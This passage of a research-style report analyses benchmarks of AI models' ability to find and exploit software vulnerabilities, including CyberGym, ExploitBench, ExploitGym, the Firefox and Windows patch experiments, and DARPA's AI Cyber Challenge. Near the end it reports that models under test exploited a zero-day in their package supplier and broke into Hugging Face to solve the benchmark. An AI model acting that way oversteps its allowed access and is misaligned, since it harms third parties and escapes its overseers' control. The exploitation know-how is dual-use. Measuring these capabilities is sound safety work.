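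Repairing a known crash is a different task from finding a flaw, and a model might be good at one and poor at the other, so the difference between the first two columns may reflect more than the value of a hint. The last two columns show the effect of a missing hint more clearly. Only a third to a half of the successful end-to-end runs dealt with the original flaw. GPT-5.4 fixed some flaw in about two thirds of the projects' old versions, but fixed the original one in little more than a fifth.

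A larger budget can partly make up for the lack of a hint. Opus 4.6's success rate rose from 37.9% to 62.6% when the spending limit was removed. A model that has to search hundreds of thousands of lines of code spends much of its budget before it has anything to test. A description of the vulnerability would save it most of that search. A low score without a hint may therefore mean only that the run ended too soon.

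A model may also have read about these flaws in training, which could act as a hint. Shi and colleagues compared each model's results on flaws disclosed before and after its training data ended. Opus 4.5 did about equally well on both, at 19.4% before and 18.8% after. GPT-5.2 fell from 21.7% to 13.0%, a difference that could be due to chance but is too large to dismiss.

One passage in the paper seems to contradict the claim that the agent gets no description of the vulnerability. In its account of a typical successful run, the agent starts by picking keywords out of such a description. But if the agents had descriptions, Opus 4.5 would surely have dealt with the original flaw in more than 7.6% of cases, since it scored 51% on CyberGym, where it did have them. The passage may be left over from the earlier benchmark.

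### The patch as a hint

An attacker can compare the code before and after a security patch, work out the flaw, and use it against systems that haven't installed the update. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tested how well Anthropic's models can do this.

The first experiment used 18 patches for the JavaScript engine in the Firefox browser. For each patch, the model got the changes to the source code, the severity rating, the name of the affected component, and working copies of the engine from before and after the fix. The researchers removed the maintainers' test for the flaw, which might have revealed how to trigger it. In three attempts per patch, Claude Mythos Preview produced PoCs for 14 of the flaws and built exploits for eight of them. Opus 4.8 produced 11 PoCs and two exploits, and the older Opus 4.5 produced two PoCs and no exploits.

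The second experiment used 21 patches for the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel's source code isn't public, so the model worked with the compiled programs, an automatic reconstruction of the code, a comparison of the old and new versions, and Microsoft's short advisory. Mythos Preview crashed the system through 18 of the flaws. For eight, it built a full exploit chain that took an ordinary user account to complete control of the machine. The exploit work cost $15,700 in model fees, or about $2,000 per working chain. Opus 4.8 caused crashes with 15 of the flaws but didn't complete a chain for any of them.

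Memorisation probably doesn't explain the Windows results, because Microsoft published the patches after the models' training data ended. But Xiao and colleagues didn't test the agent without the patch, so these experiments don't show how much it helped. Comparing Windows with Firefox doesn't show how much source code helps either, because only the Windows agent had the advisory and the two systems have different defences.

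### Has the gap narrowed?

Models have improved so much without hints that describing the vulnerability to them now makes far less difference, provided that any flaw counts as a success. The table compares results with and without a hint. As before, the factor is an odds ratio, here the odds of success with the hint divided by the odds without it.

| Model | Test | Without the hint | With the hint | Factor | Source |
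|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 15 known flaws | 7% | 87% | 91 | Fang and colleagues |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | BountyBench | 5% | 67.5% | 39 | Zhang and colleagues |
| o3 | BountyBench | 12.5% | 47.5% | 6.3 | Zhang and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | CVE-Bench (results section) | 13% | 25% | 2.3 | Zhu and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | CyberGym-E2E and CyberGym | 66% | 74% | 1.4 | Shi and colleagues; Epoch AI |

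The last row is the only one with a 2026 model, and it is also the roughest comparison. The score without a hint comes from CyberGym-E2E, with no spending limit and credit for any crash, while the score with a hint comes from CyberGym, where the crash must also disappear in the repaired version. The two suites share some data but not all their tasks. With the $10 limit, Opus 4.6 triggered a crash in only 39.7% of the end-to-end tasks, and the factor would be 4.3. If only the original flaw counted, the factor would be about 8 even without the limit.

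The older rows also show that the gap depends on the test as much as on the model. GPT-4o's factor on CVE-Bench is much lower than that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model, on BountyBench. The table therefore doesn't show a steady decline from 91 to 1.4.

The rise in unhinted scores is better evidence that the gap is narrowing. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% on CVE-Bench, so if that result holds up, a description could add at most ten points. In September 2026, Anthropic's strongest models found a flaw in about 80% of trials even on fully patched open-source projects, where there was no guarantee that one existed.

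Finding one *particular* flaw without a hint remains much harder. GPT-5.4 did so in only 22% of cases, partly because it could stop after the first flaw it repaired. Shi and colleagues suggest asking agents to find as many flaws as possible, which would show how much of this gap comes from stopping early. Running the same 2026 model on the same CyberGym tasks at all four levels, with enough budget to finish the search, would measure the effect of the hint more cleanly.

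### Which hints do real attackers have?

An attacker who follows public patches to open-source software usually has the old code, the new code, the changes between them and some description of the flaw. CyberGym's most detailed level is close to this situation, and Wang, Shi and colleagues designed it to simulate attacks on systems that haven't yet installed a patch. It provides slightly too much information, because the crash trace comes from a working PoC that an outsider may not have. The Windows experiment is closer still, since the model had only information that was public on the day of the patch.

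The standard CyberGym level, which provides a description but no patch, fits an attacker who follows patches less well. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) calls it the most realistic of the four levels because the higher ones leak parts of the solution. That is reasonable for a developer trying to reproduce a problem from a bug report. But Wang, Shi and colleagues derived the descriptions from the messages that accompanied the patches. An outsider who could read such a message could normally read the patch too, so the supposed leak is public information to this attacker.

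CVE-Bench's summary condition represents an attacker who has read only the CVE entry. The benchmark's applications are open-source, so a real attacker could often get the code and the fix as well. Scores in this condition may therefore understate what the same model could do with a little research.

Someone hunting for unknown flaws has no description or patch. The tests closest to this situation are the end-to-end setting of CyberGym-E2E, BountyBench's Detect task without a hint, and CyberGym's code-only level. For an attacker, the score should count any useful flaw, because an attacker doesn't need the specific one the testers recorded. A defender has more reason to care about particular flaws, since repairing one leaves the others open to attack. All three tests still guarantee that the code contains a flaw, which a real hunter can't assume.

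These two kinds of attacker can overlap. In CyberGym, agents exposed 17 incomplete patches while trying to reproduce known flaws. An attacker working from such a patch could find a flaw that is still exploitable on updated systems.

A score that depends on a hint can still measure danger well. Xiao and colleagues attribute a large share of real-world harm to N-days, and in those attacks the hint is public. The time needed to turn a patch into an attack used to protect users. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, 16 of 25 such flaws took a month or more to exploit. Mythos Preview built its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour. For the Firefox patches in the experiment, the median wait between the public fix and the release containing it was 19 days.

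## Does triggering a bug predict building a working exploit?

A model's success at triggering bugs predicts fairly well how it ranks against other models at building exploits, but poorly predicts how many exploits it can build. Claude Mythos Preview triggered only modestly more of CyberGym's known flaws than Claude Opus 4.6, but it built ten times as many working exploits on ExploitGym and about 90 times as many in Anthropic's Firefox experiment.

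CyberGym, AIxCC and several other tests of real vulnerabilities count a crash as success, so their scores mostly measure triggering a bug, which is easier than building a working exploit. Epoch AI treats finding flaws and exploiting them as separate abilities, and an attacker needs both.

### From a crash to control of the program

An attacker can crash a program without controlling much of it, but an exploit has to put the right value in the right place and keep the program running afterwards.

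Lee and Brumley group ExploitBench's 16 abilities into five stages on the way to a working browser exploit.

| Stage | What the agent has to do | Abilities checked |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Run the faulty code | 2 |
| Trigger | Make the old version misbehave, usually in a way the repaired one does not | 3 |
| Control inside the sandbox | Locate and forge objects, and read and write memory, within the engine's own confined area | 4 |
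| Control outside the sandbox | Learn where the program keeps things, and read and write memory anywhere in it | 5 |
| Takeover | Redirect the program, then run code of the agent's choice | 2 |

People typically need years of specialised training to go from triggering bugs to taking control of the target, according to Bugcrowd, a bug-bounty company where Brumley also works.

Mitigations mostly obstruct the later stages of building an exploit. When the memory layout changes at random, the attacker first has to find out where code and data are, and a wrong guess usually crashes the program. Chrome's V8 engine also has a sandbox that confines damaged objects to one region of memory, so an attacker who can read and write freely inside that region still needs a way out. Neither defence prevents the original bug from causing a crash.

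Because an exploit needs every step to work, modest differences between models multiply. Suppose four steps remain after the crash, and a model's chance at each step doesn't depend on the others. A model that manages each step 90% of the time completes the exploit with probability

0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66,

while a model that manages each step half the time completes it with probability

0.5⁴ ≈ 0.06.

The first model would build about ten times as many exploits, even if both triggered every bug.

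### How far models get on ExploitBench

For each of ExploitBench's 41 V8 bugs, the agent starts with the patch and has 300 turns, each with one round of thinking and one tool call. Lee and Brumley ran each model three times on every bug and credited it with anything it achieved in any run.

The grader tests whether an agent can actually read or write memory. To check reading, for example, it puts a random number somewhere in memory, and the agent's code has to return that number. To check takeover, it generates a random value that the agent's code has to use in an action that ordinary JavaScript can't perform. It repeats the checks three times with different memory layouts, so an agent can't pass by hard-coding an address that worked once. Agents submitted 429 inputs with hard-coded addresses, and none earned credit.

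The table shows how many of the 41 bugs each model took to each stage.

| Model | Reach | Trigger | Inside the sandbox | Outside the sandbox | Code execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
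| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 38 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 40 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The patch shows where the faulty code is, and every model could reach nearly all of it. Every model triggered some of the bugs, though the weakest two triggered only five or six. Some patches include a test that demonstrates part of the problem, so even the trigger scores may overstate the models' ability.

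The models differ sharply in how often they escape the sandbox. GPT-5.5 triggered 27 bugs, almost three quarters as many as Mythos Preview, but got outside the sandbox on only two and never ran its own code. Triggering more bugs doesn't always mean gaining control inside the sandbox more often, either. Gemini 3.1 Pro triggered fewer than GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.7 but gained control on more of them.

Lee and Brumley write that Mythos Preview met no barrier within the ladder, but they base this on the 21 bugs where it had already escaped the sandbox. It had gained control inside the sandbox on 35 bugs and failed to escape on 14 of them. The sandbox was the biggest obstacle for the strongest model too.

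They also argue that the weaker models lacked reasoning ability rather than time, and report that the failed runs didn't cluster at the 300-turn limit. Their other argument is weaker. They describe each stage as taking roughly ten times as many turns as the one before, but Mythos Preview's successful runs averaged 63 turns to reach the faulty code, 139 to gain control inside the sandbox and 206 to gain control outside it.

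#### Eighteen or 21 bugs?

Anthropic and the press usually report that Mythos Preview exploited 21 of 41 bugs. Cheng and colleagues explain that this figure combines two sets of runs. In the second set, the test program prompted the model to keep trying if it stopped early and to wrap up as the limit approached. Mythos Preview reached code execution on 18 bugs without these prompts and on 16 with them. A total of 21 means it exploited 13 bugs in both sets, five only without the prompts and three only with them. Which bugs a model exploits therefore depends partly on luck, even with three runs per bug.

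GPT-5.5 did slightly better in OpenAI's scaffold, Codex, where it reached code execution on one bug in the paper and on two in the public ranking. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* reports that Mythos Preview averaged 9.55 over the 16 abilities without the extra prompts and 9.90 with them.

Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Mythos 5.1 reports averages of 11.80 and 12.61. The newer model ran its own code in 222 of 410 runs, or 54%. This figure counts runs instead of bugs, so it isn't directly comparable with 18 of 41. However, only 41 of Mythos Preview's 123 unprompted runs got outside the sandbox, so it probably ran its own code in at most a third of the 123. GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on the same public bugs is harder to interpret because it scored much lower on V8 flaws from summer 2026.

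### Exploits across user programs, V8 and the kernel

ExploitGym is broader and mostly measures whether an agent can build an exploit once it can trigger the bug. Of its 898 flaws, 520 are in ordinary user programs from 161 projects, 185 are in V8 and 193 are in the Linux kernel. Wang and colleagues gave the agent an input that triggers each flaw and two hours to turn it into an exploit, with the main mitigations switched off. They then reran the successful cases with the mitigations on.

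| Model | Exploits of the intended flaw | Flags by any flaw | Still successful with mitigations on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 226 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 210 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 65 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 36 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 18 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 11 | 0 |

Five of these models also appear in the ExploitBench results. Ranked by bugs triggered on ExploitBench, they are Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.1. Their ranking by exploits on ExploitGym is the same, except that Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro swap places. The rank correlation is 0.9, and only five of the 120 possible orders would match at least this closely. Triggering bugs therefore helps predict which model will build more exploits.

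The gap between two models in bugs triggered doesn't predict the size of the gap in exploits built. GPT-5.5 triggered 27 bugs on ExploitBench and Gemini 3.1 Pro triggered 23, but on ExploitGym GPT-5.5 built 120 exploits and Gemini 3.1 Pro built 12. Similarly, in the Windows patch experiment, Opus 4.8 came close to Mythos Preview on crashes but couldn't complete an exploit chain.

#### Effort and time

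Some of the gap on ExploitGym comes from models stopping early. Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often did so after concluding that a flaw wasn't exploitable. Opus 4.7 averaged 14 minutes per task and built about half as many exploits as the older Opus 4.6, which averaged 67 minutes. Opus 4.7's low score may partly result from stopping too soon.

More time helps some models much more than others. When Wang and colleagues allowed six hours per task, Mythos Preview went from 127 exploits after two hours to 204 after six, while Opus 4.6 went from 15 to 16. The two models' crash scores did not predict which one would keep improving. A short time limit can therefore understate the gap between a strong model and a weak one.

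#### Any flaw or the intended one

The gap between the two models also depends on what is counted. Mythos Preview built 31% more exploits of the intended flaws than GPT-5.5, but captured only 8% more flags. GPT-5.5 captured 90 of its 210 flags without exploiting the intended flaw. When agents used a different flaw, they had usually found a more useful one near the one assigned, though in a few cases they gave up on the assigned flaw and searched for another. An attacker could use either kind, so the flag count is the better measure of danger, while counting only exploits of the intended flaw is better for judging how serious that flaw is.

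A second model decides whether the agent used the intended flaw. Wang and colleagues compared two such judges with human labels on 58 cases. The GPT-5.5 judge matched the human label in all 58, and the Claude Opus 4.6 judge in 56. In both of its errors, the Claude judge gave the agent credit for exploiting an unrelated flaw. Only the Claude judge assessed the Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview runs, so their scores may be very slightly too high.

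A model's skill at building exploits also varies with the target. Mythos Preview built more exploits overall, but GPT-5.5 built more for the Linux kernel, 22 to 12. Both models exploited 91 of the same flaws, while only Mythos Preview exploited another 66 and only GPT-5.5 another 29. Wang and colleagues describe V8 as substantially harder than user programs, but Mythos Preview succeeded on about 21% of the flaws in each. For the strongest models, V8's difficulty seems to come largely from its defences, which were off in these runs.

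Later scores are higher. An updated GPT-5.5-Cyber has reached 39.5%, and Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 outperformed Mythos 5 on an 869-task version of ExploitGym. In Anthropic's newer runs, each model judged its own exploits, which is a weaker check than independent judging.

### What mitigations do to the scores

Switching the mitigations on eliminated 71% of Mythos Preview's exploits, 83% of GPT-5.5's and 94% of GPT-5.4's. It also eliminated all 38 exploits built by the other four models. The mitigations widened the relative gaps between the leading models. Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.4 grew from about three times as many exploits to 15 times as many.

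The true effect may be somewhat smaller than these percentages. Wang and colleagues reran only the successful cases, and a model that succeeded once might fail on a second attempt even with nothing changed. Rerunning the same cases with the mitigations still off would show how many successes disappear by chance. The mitigated totals could also be slightly low, because nobody reran the cases that failed the first time.

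In one of GPT-5.4's successes, the supplied input stopped only a special debugging build of V8 and produced a harmless error message in the normal build. With mitigations off, GPT-5.4 still turned the flaw into code execution in 71 minutes, for $15.80 in model fees, but it could not do so with them on.

The same case shows that an exploit doesn't require a crash. Some flaws in V8's compiler make it produce incorrect code without breaking any memory rule, so a crash detector may miss them. A test that counts only crashes would give a model no credit for recognising such a flaw, even if the model could exploit it.

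On V8 with mitigations enabled, Mythos Preview reached code execution on 18 of ExploitBench's 41 bugs (44%) but succeeded on only 17 of ExploitGym's 185 (9%). ExploitBench allowed three runs per bug and supplied the patch, which ExploitGym withholds by default. According to Epoch AI, experts also know or strongly suspect that ExploitBench's bugs are exploitable, while ExploitGym includes many crashes that may not be. Neither percentage is a general rate for turning browser bugs into exploits.

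### The Firefox experiment

*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated high severity. Anthropic then had the model try to exploit these vulnerabilities, and it succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, which built 181 working exploits and gained partial control of the program's execution in 29 more attempts.

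Anthropic has since standardized the format, giving the agent 50 groups of crashes and five attempts from each, for 250 in total. To succeed, the agent has to read a secret and copy it to another directory, which the JavaScript engine doesn't normally allow. Whichever group it starts from, the agent can look through all the crashes and choose the most promising one, so many attempts can end with an exploit of the same bug.

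Most of Mythos Preview's successes depended on very few bugs. *Firefox 147*, a summary of the model's system card, reports that its rate of full exploits falls to 4.4% when the two easiest bugs are removed. The gap between Opus 4.6's 2 successes and Mythos Preview's 181 is still real, since Opus 4.6 had access to those bugs too. But it measures how reliably the models exploited a few easy bugs, so it doesn't mean that Mythos Preview could exploit 90 times as many different flaws.

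Among newer models, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of the 250 attempts, Mythos 5 in 221 and Opus 5 in 131. Even an advanced intermediate step, such as gaining partial control, can be a poor predictor of a finished exploit. Opus 5 gained at least partial control in 87% of its attempts, almost as often as Mythos 5 at 90%, but it finished the exploit in only 60% of those cases, compared with 98% for Mythos 5.

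### Anthropic's crash ladder

In the Firefox and ExploitGym experiments, the agent starts from a known crash. In Anthropic's test on OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for automatically testing open-source software, the agent has to find a flaw in up-to-date software itself and then exploit it as far as it can. Anthropic grades the worst crash on five levels, from a basic memory error to complete control over what the program does next.

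Carlini and colleagues ran each model once on about 7,000 entry points, the places where a test program feeds data into a project. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each caused between 150 and 175 crashes at the lowest level, about 100 at the second and one at the third. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at the two lowest levels, a little over twice as many as Opus 4.6, and a handful at the third and fourth. It also took complete control of ten targets, while Opus 4.6 took complete control of none.

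Even for Mythos Preview, fewer than 2% of the crashes led to complete control. Many of the others may come from bugs that don't allow control at all, so they aren't necessarily failures by the model. The rate for a random crash is naturally much lower than for ExploitBench's selected bugs.

Anthropic's newest models now find flaws at about the same rate on this test and differ only in how often they take complete control. The September 2026 results come from about 830 entry points for which Anthropic already had crashing inputs, although the agents worked on fully patched builds without clues. The models' success rate of about 80% at finding flaws therefore can't be compared with the much lower crash rate on the original 7,000 entry points, and it doesn't show that 80% of all open-source projects contain a flaw the models can find.

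Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that Anthropic's November model is better at finding vulnerabilities. This could help defenders repair more flaws, but on its own it is weak evidence that the model builds more exploits.

### Software with fewer stages

Turning a crash into control of a program typically takes many steps when the software has strong memory defences. Lee and Brumley describe exploiting a web application as essentially one step, because an agent that can make the application reveal its database has already achieved the attack. Detection scores may therefore predict success at exploiting web applications better than success at exploiting browsers, though the BountyBench results show that agents' detection and exploitation scores can still differ widely.

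Cheng and colleagues had Anthropic's models find and exploit flaws in 12 smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. Real attacks on these contracts became public after the models' training data ended. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took $35 million in simulated money, about 75% more than the next-best model. This is a much smaller lead than on ExploitGym, but a few valuable contracts can dominate the dollar total, so it doesn't reliably show the difference in skill.

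### What the agents were given

ExploitBench, ExploitGym and the Firefox experiment all supply a known bug, so their scores are most relevant to attacks on systems that haven't installed an update. A zero-day attack would also require the agent to find a suitable flaw. Multiplying a discovery rate by an exploit rate wouldn't give a reliable estimate, because the bugs that are easiest to find may not be the easiest to exploit.

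The targets also lack some of a complete product's defences. ExploitGym's main scores are for software with standard mitigations turned off. The Firefox experiment uses the browser's JavaScript engine without the process sandbox that would normally contain an attack. ExploitBench keeps V8's defences on, but code execution there is roughly equivalent to controlling one browser tab, so an attacker would still have to escape to the rest of the computer. Outside these benchmarks, Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview produced a browser exploit that combined four vulnerabilities and escaped both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's.

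An exploit that works in a test may also be unreliable elsewhere. ExploitBench specifies the version of V8, whereas a real attacker may not know which version a victim is running and may get only one attempt. Lee and Brumley don't measure how well an exploit works under such conditions, or whether it can avoid security software. In one case, however, Mythos Preview built an almost perfectly reliable exploit for a bug whose public exploits worked only some of the time. Lee and the developer of an earlier exploit had discussed the same approach but dismissed it as too complicated.

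Scores can also miss attacks outside the assigned task. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym with the models' usual safeguards removed and limited internet access. According to Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026), the models exploited a zero-day in the system that supplied them with software packages, then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to try to solve the benchmark. No ExploitGym task requires an agent to find an unknown flaw or enter a company's network.

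## What do vulnerabilities planted in real projects show?

When test designers plant vulnerabilities in real projects, the agent still has to search real code, but the designers can count the flaws it misses by checking its finds against a list of those they inserted. They can't get that count from a search of ordinary software.

In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), seven automated systems together found 54 of 63 planted flaws and at least 18 real ones. The planted flaws were probably much easier to find than natural ones, so the competition's records don't show that such systems would find most of the flaws in a similar project.

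### Inserting flaws by tool or by hand

LAVA, an early tool for planting flaws automatically, runs a program on a sample input and tracks each input byte through the program. It looks for bytes that the program reads but hardly uses, and for a later point in the run where it can add a memory error. The error occurs only if those bytes hold a "magic" value. *Chaff Bugs* (2018) explains that every flaw comes with an input that triggers it, so testers can easily confirm that the flaw exists.

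LAVA flaws are difficult for fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of altered inputs and watch for crashes. If the magic value is four bytes long, a random guess has a chance of one in 2³², or about one in 4.3 billion, of hitting it. The flaws are trivial for a model that reads the source code, because it can see the value there. *Automated Customized Bug-Benchmark Generation* (2019) says it is unclear how realistic this magic-value pattern is. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) introduces a harder version in which three pieces of input data must satisfy an equation, but that condition is just as artificial.

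*EvilCoder* (2020) takes the opposite approach and makes sound code vulnerable by removing the safety checks that protect dangerous operations from an attacker's data. These flaws look more like a programmer's oversight, such as the missing length check in the guestbook. However, the tool can only plant flaws in places that its own code analysis finds, which may favour detectors that use the same kind of analysis.

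Tools can plant flaws with little effort, but the flaws tend to be alike. *An Empirical Study on Benchmarks of Artificial Software Vulnerabilities* (2020) describes the bugs in two automatically generated collections, LAVA-M and Rode0day, as structurally similar. Finding hundreds of them may therefore take a detector little more skill than finding one. Experts wrote most of the flaws for AIxCC by hand, as they had for DARPA's earlier Cyber Grand Challenge.

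### How planted flaws differ from natural ones

Years of review and fuzzing have probably removed many of the easy natural flaws from a well-tested project, but planted flaws haven't been through that screening. Designers must also put planted flaws where the supplied test programs can reach them, because otherwise they couldn't be scored. In three AIxCC projects, including the network analyser Wireshark, the organisers made most of the flaws easy to find because they wanted to test repairs.

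Hand-written flaws can also look artificial. In *Two-year Recap*, lkmidas, a member of the finalist team 42-b3yond-6ug, describes flaws from the practice rounds that were triggered only if the input contained a string such as "crashycrashy". Zhang and colleagues report that at least three flaws in the final were backdoors in the style of a CTF task. They were labelled with a "flag" string in the code, and a team could fix them by deleting the backdoor code.

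The code's history may also reveal a planted flaw, because an inserted change might stand out from those around it. *Direction for Detection* (2024) reports that AIxCC's organisers inserted flaws into the projects' commit history, the record of every change, and that teams had to identify the changes responsible. Theori's *Inside the brain of a hacking robot* (2025), which walks through logs from the third-placed system, says that the system had only the code, not its history.

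Another clue remained in the final. In the challenges limited to a recent change, the changes with a planted flaw ran from 163 to 1,407 lines, while those without one ran from about 3,200 to more than a million. A system could have told them apart by size alone, although there is no report that any did. (Zhang and colleagues' text mentions eight challenges without a planted flaw, but their detailed tables show 12, of which five were changes and seven were whole projects.)

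Writing new flaws reduces contamination but doesn't always remove it. One challenge used a July 2013 version of the Java logging library Log4j with an expression-injection flaw that sounds very similar to Log4Shell, the well-known Log4j vulnerability made public in 2021.

### The rules of the AI Cyber Challenge

Seven of the 42 teams that entered AIxCC reached the August 2025 final. Their systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's technical report, states that the systems had no internet access except to approved models and the resources needed to build the software.

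The 48 scored challenges were 16 full scans and 32 delta scans. In a full scan, a system had 12 hours to search a whole project, and any flaw counted. In a delta scan, it had six hours and also received a recent change to the code, and only flaws that the change had introduced or made reachable counted.

Systems could earn points in four ways:

- up to 2 points for an input that triggered a flaw;
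- up to 6 for a patch that fixed the flaw and preserved the program's functions;
- up to 1 for judging whether a supplied warning about the code was correct;
- up to 7 for correctly linking the findings about one flaw, with a penalty of up to 7 for a wrong link.

Wrong submissions reduced a system's score on each challenge through a multiplier, which Team Atlanta, the winner, gives as

1 − (1 − r)⁴,

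where r is the share of submissions that were correct. A system that was right 90% of the time lost almost nothing, and one that was right half the time lost only 6%. This is very lenient compared with real maintainers, who have to spend time on every false report.

The rules also made the final ranking a poor measure of skill at finding flaws. Team Atlanta earned only about 80 of its 393 points by triggering flaws. 42-b3yond-6ug earned the second-most points for discovery but finished sixth overall, largely because it lost most of its points for patches to a bug in its submission system.

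### From 37% to 77% or 86%

In the semifinal, the competing systems found 22 of the 59 planted flaws (37%) and patched 15 (DARPA, 2024). In the final, they found 54 of 70 (77%) and patched 43 (61%), according to *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, the slides that Carney, the programme manager, prepared for the award ceremony.

The organisers later recounted and found that there had been only 63 planted flaws. The numbers found and patched stayed the same, so the percentages rose to 86% found and 68% patched. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) includes the correction, but at one point describes the 68% as a share of the flaws identified, when it is a share of all 63. The systems patched 80% of the planted flaws they found.

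The increase from 37% to 86% partly reflects better models and engineering, but the test changed too. The semifinal included the Linux kernel, which the final dropped. According to lkmidas, each system ran only once in the semifinal, on a budget hundreds of times smaller than in the final. In the final, 30 of the 63 planted flaws lay within a short code change, so the systems had far less code to search for those flaws.

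No single system found 54 planted flaws. Zhang and colleagues' submission records imply that Team Atlanta, the winner, triggered 43 distinct flaws. That count includes real flaws, so the team triggered at most 68% of the planted ones.

### What the systems owed to fuzzing and to language models

After the competition, Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer on the vulnerable test programs, and it found 34 of the 63 planted flaws over three runs. They gave it 16 processor cores and up to six hours for each program. It found 30 of the 40 flaws in C projects but only 4 of the 23 in Java projects, partly because the Java projects require more structured input.

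The competing systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed. If DARPA's total of 54 comes from the same data, the plain fuzzer also found the other 32, or 59% of everything the systems found. On the same assumption, neither the fuzzer nor any team found seven of the planted flaws.

The additional 22 were probably due mostly to language models. Three teams used little more than basic fuzzing and language models, yet each triggered several flaws that the fuzzer missed. Triggering some of these flaws required a valid PDF or spreadsheet, which random changes easily break. Others were reachable only after the program had decompressed or decoded the input. A model can read the code, work out the format and write a suitable input.

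The models were most useful in delta scans, when they were given a code change to examine. The 22 flaws that the systems added to what fuzzing could find included 15 of the 30 in delta scans, but only 7 of the 33 in full scans. Two teams also directed their fuzzers towards the changed code, but neither team found a delta-scan flaw that the other teams missed.

The table compares the teams. The number of flaws triggered is each team's counted submissions multiplied by its accuracy, and it includes real flaws as well as planted ones.

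| Team | Final score | Discovery points, C | Discovery points, Java | Flaws triggered | Spent on language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 52.6 | 27.0 | 43 | $29,400 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 31.0 | 21.3 | 28 | $21,100 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 22.7 | 31.6 | 34 | $11,500 |
| All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 22.6 | 29.7 | 28 | $12,200 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 31.4 | 16.5 | 28 | $2,900 |
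| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 49.1 | 21.1 | 41 | $1,100 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1 | $600 |

42-b3yond-6ug relied mainly on fuzzing and spent only $1,100 on language models, yet it nearly matched Team Atlanta on C code. Theori and Fuzzing Brain, which lkmidas describes as putting language models first, led on Java. This fits the laboratory result, in which fuzzing did well on C and badly on Java.

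Spending on language models had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the final score but only about 0.54 with discovery points, probably because every team used language models to write patches, which earned more points than discoveries. But a system that kept running also had more time both to spend money and to earn points, so the correlation doesn't show that spending caused higher scores.

The two methods are also hard to separate within a system. Theori (2025) describes a complete process for triggering flaws without fuzzing, but Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) explains that when Theori's agents failed, their attempts became starting points for a fuzzer. An agent might come within a byte or two of a crash, and the fuzzer might then trigger it. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure each part's contribution by running the systems with individual parts removed. Their fuzzer also lacked the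 private collections of inputs that some teams had prepared, so its results may understate what fuzzing could do.

#### Misses caused by engineering

Many misses had little to do with the ability to find flaws. Wireshark's compiled test programs took up about a terabyte of disk space, which probably explains why Trail of Bits and Theori scored little after the middle of the competition. Team Atlanta's system silently failed on every challenge from one Java project. One flaw in the Linux component systemd crashed the program only on the second run, so systems that tested each input only once discarded a correct answer.

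Missing a planted flaw therefore doesn't prove that a system lacked the skill to find it. A system that stayed online could also score well with ordinary methods, so a high score doesn't prove advanced skill. Zhang and colleagues estimate that reliably applying standard fuzzing and a simple patching agent would have been enough to place in the top three.

### Did the leading teams also find the most real flaws?

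The semifinal systems found one real flaw, in the database program SQLite. DARPA counted 18 in the final, six in C projects and 12 in Java projects. Maintainers had independently found and patched one of the six C flaws. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, ten in C and 15 in Java. Neither DARPA nor Zhang and colleagues explain the difference, but the later count may include flaws that were still under review in August 2025.

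The teams that led on planted flaws and those that led on real ones partly overlap. Team Atlanta triggered the most flaws overall and, according to Carney's slides, the most real ones. Theori earned the most discovery points on Java and received the award for the most real Java flaws. This is weak evidence that success on planted flaws carries over to real ones. Real flaws also earned points, as *PatchIsland* (2026) notes, so a team's discovery score partly counts the real flaws it is supposed to predict. A system that ran for longer also had more chances to find both kinds.

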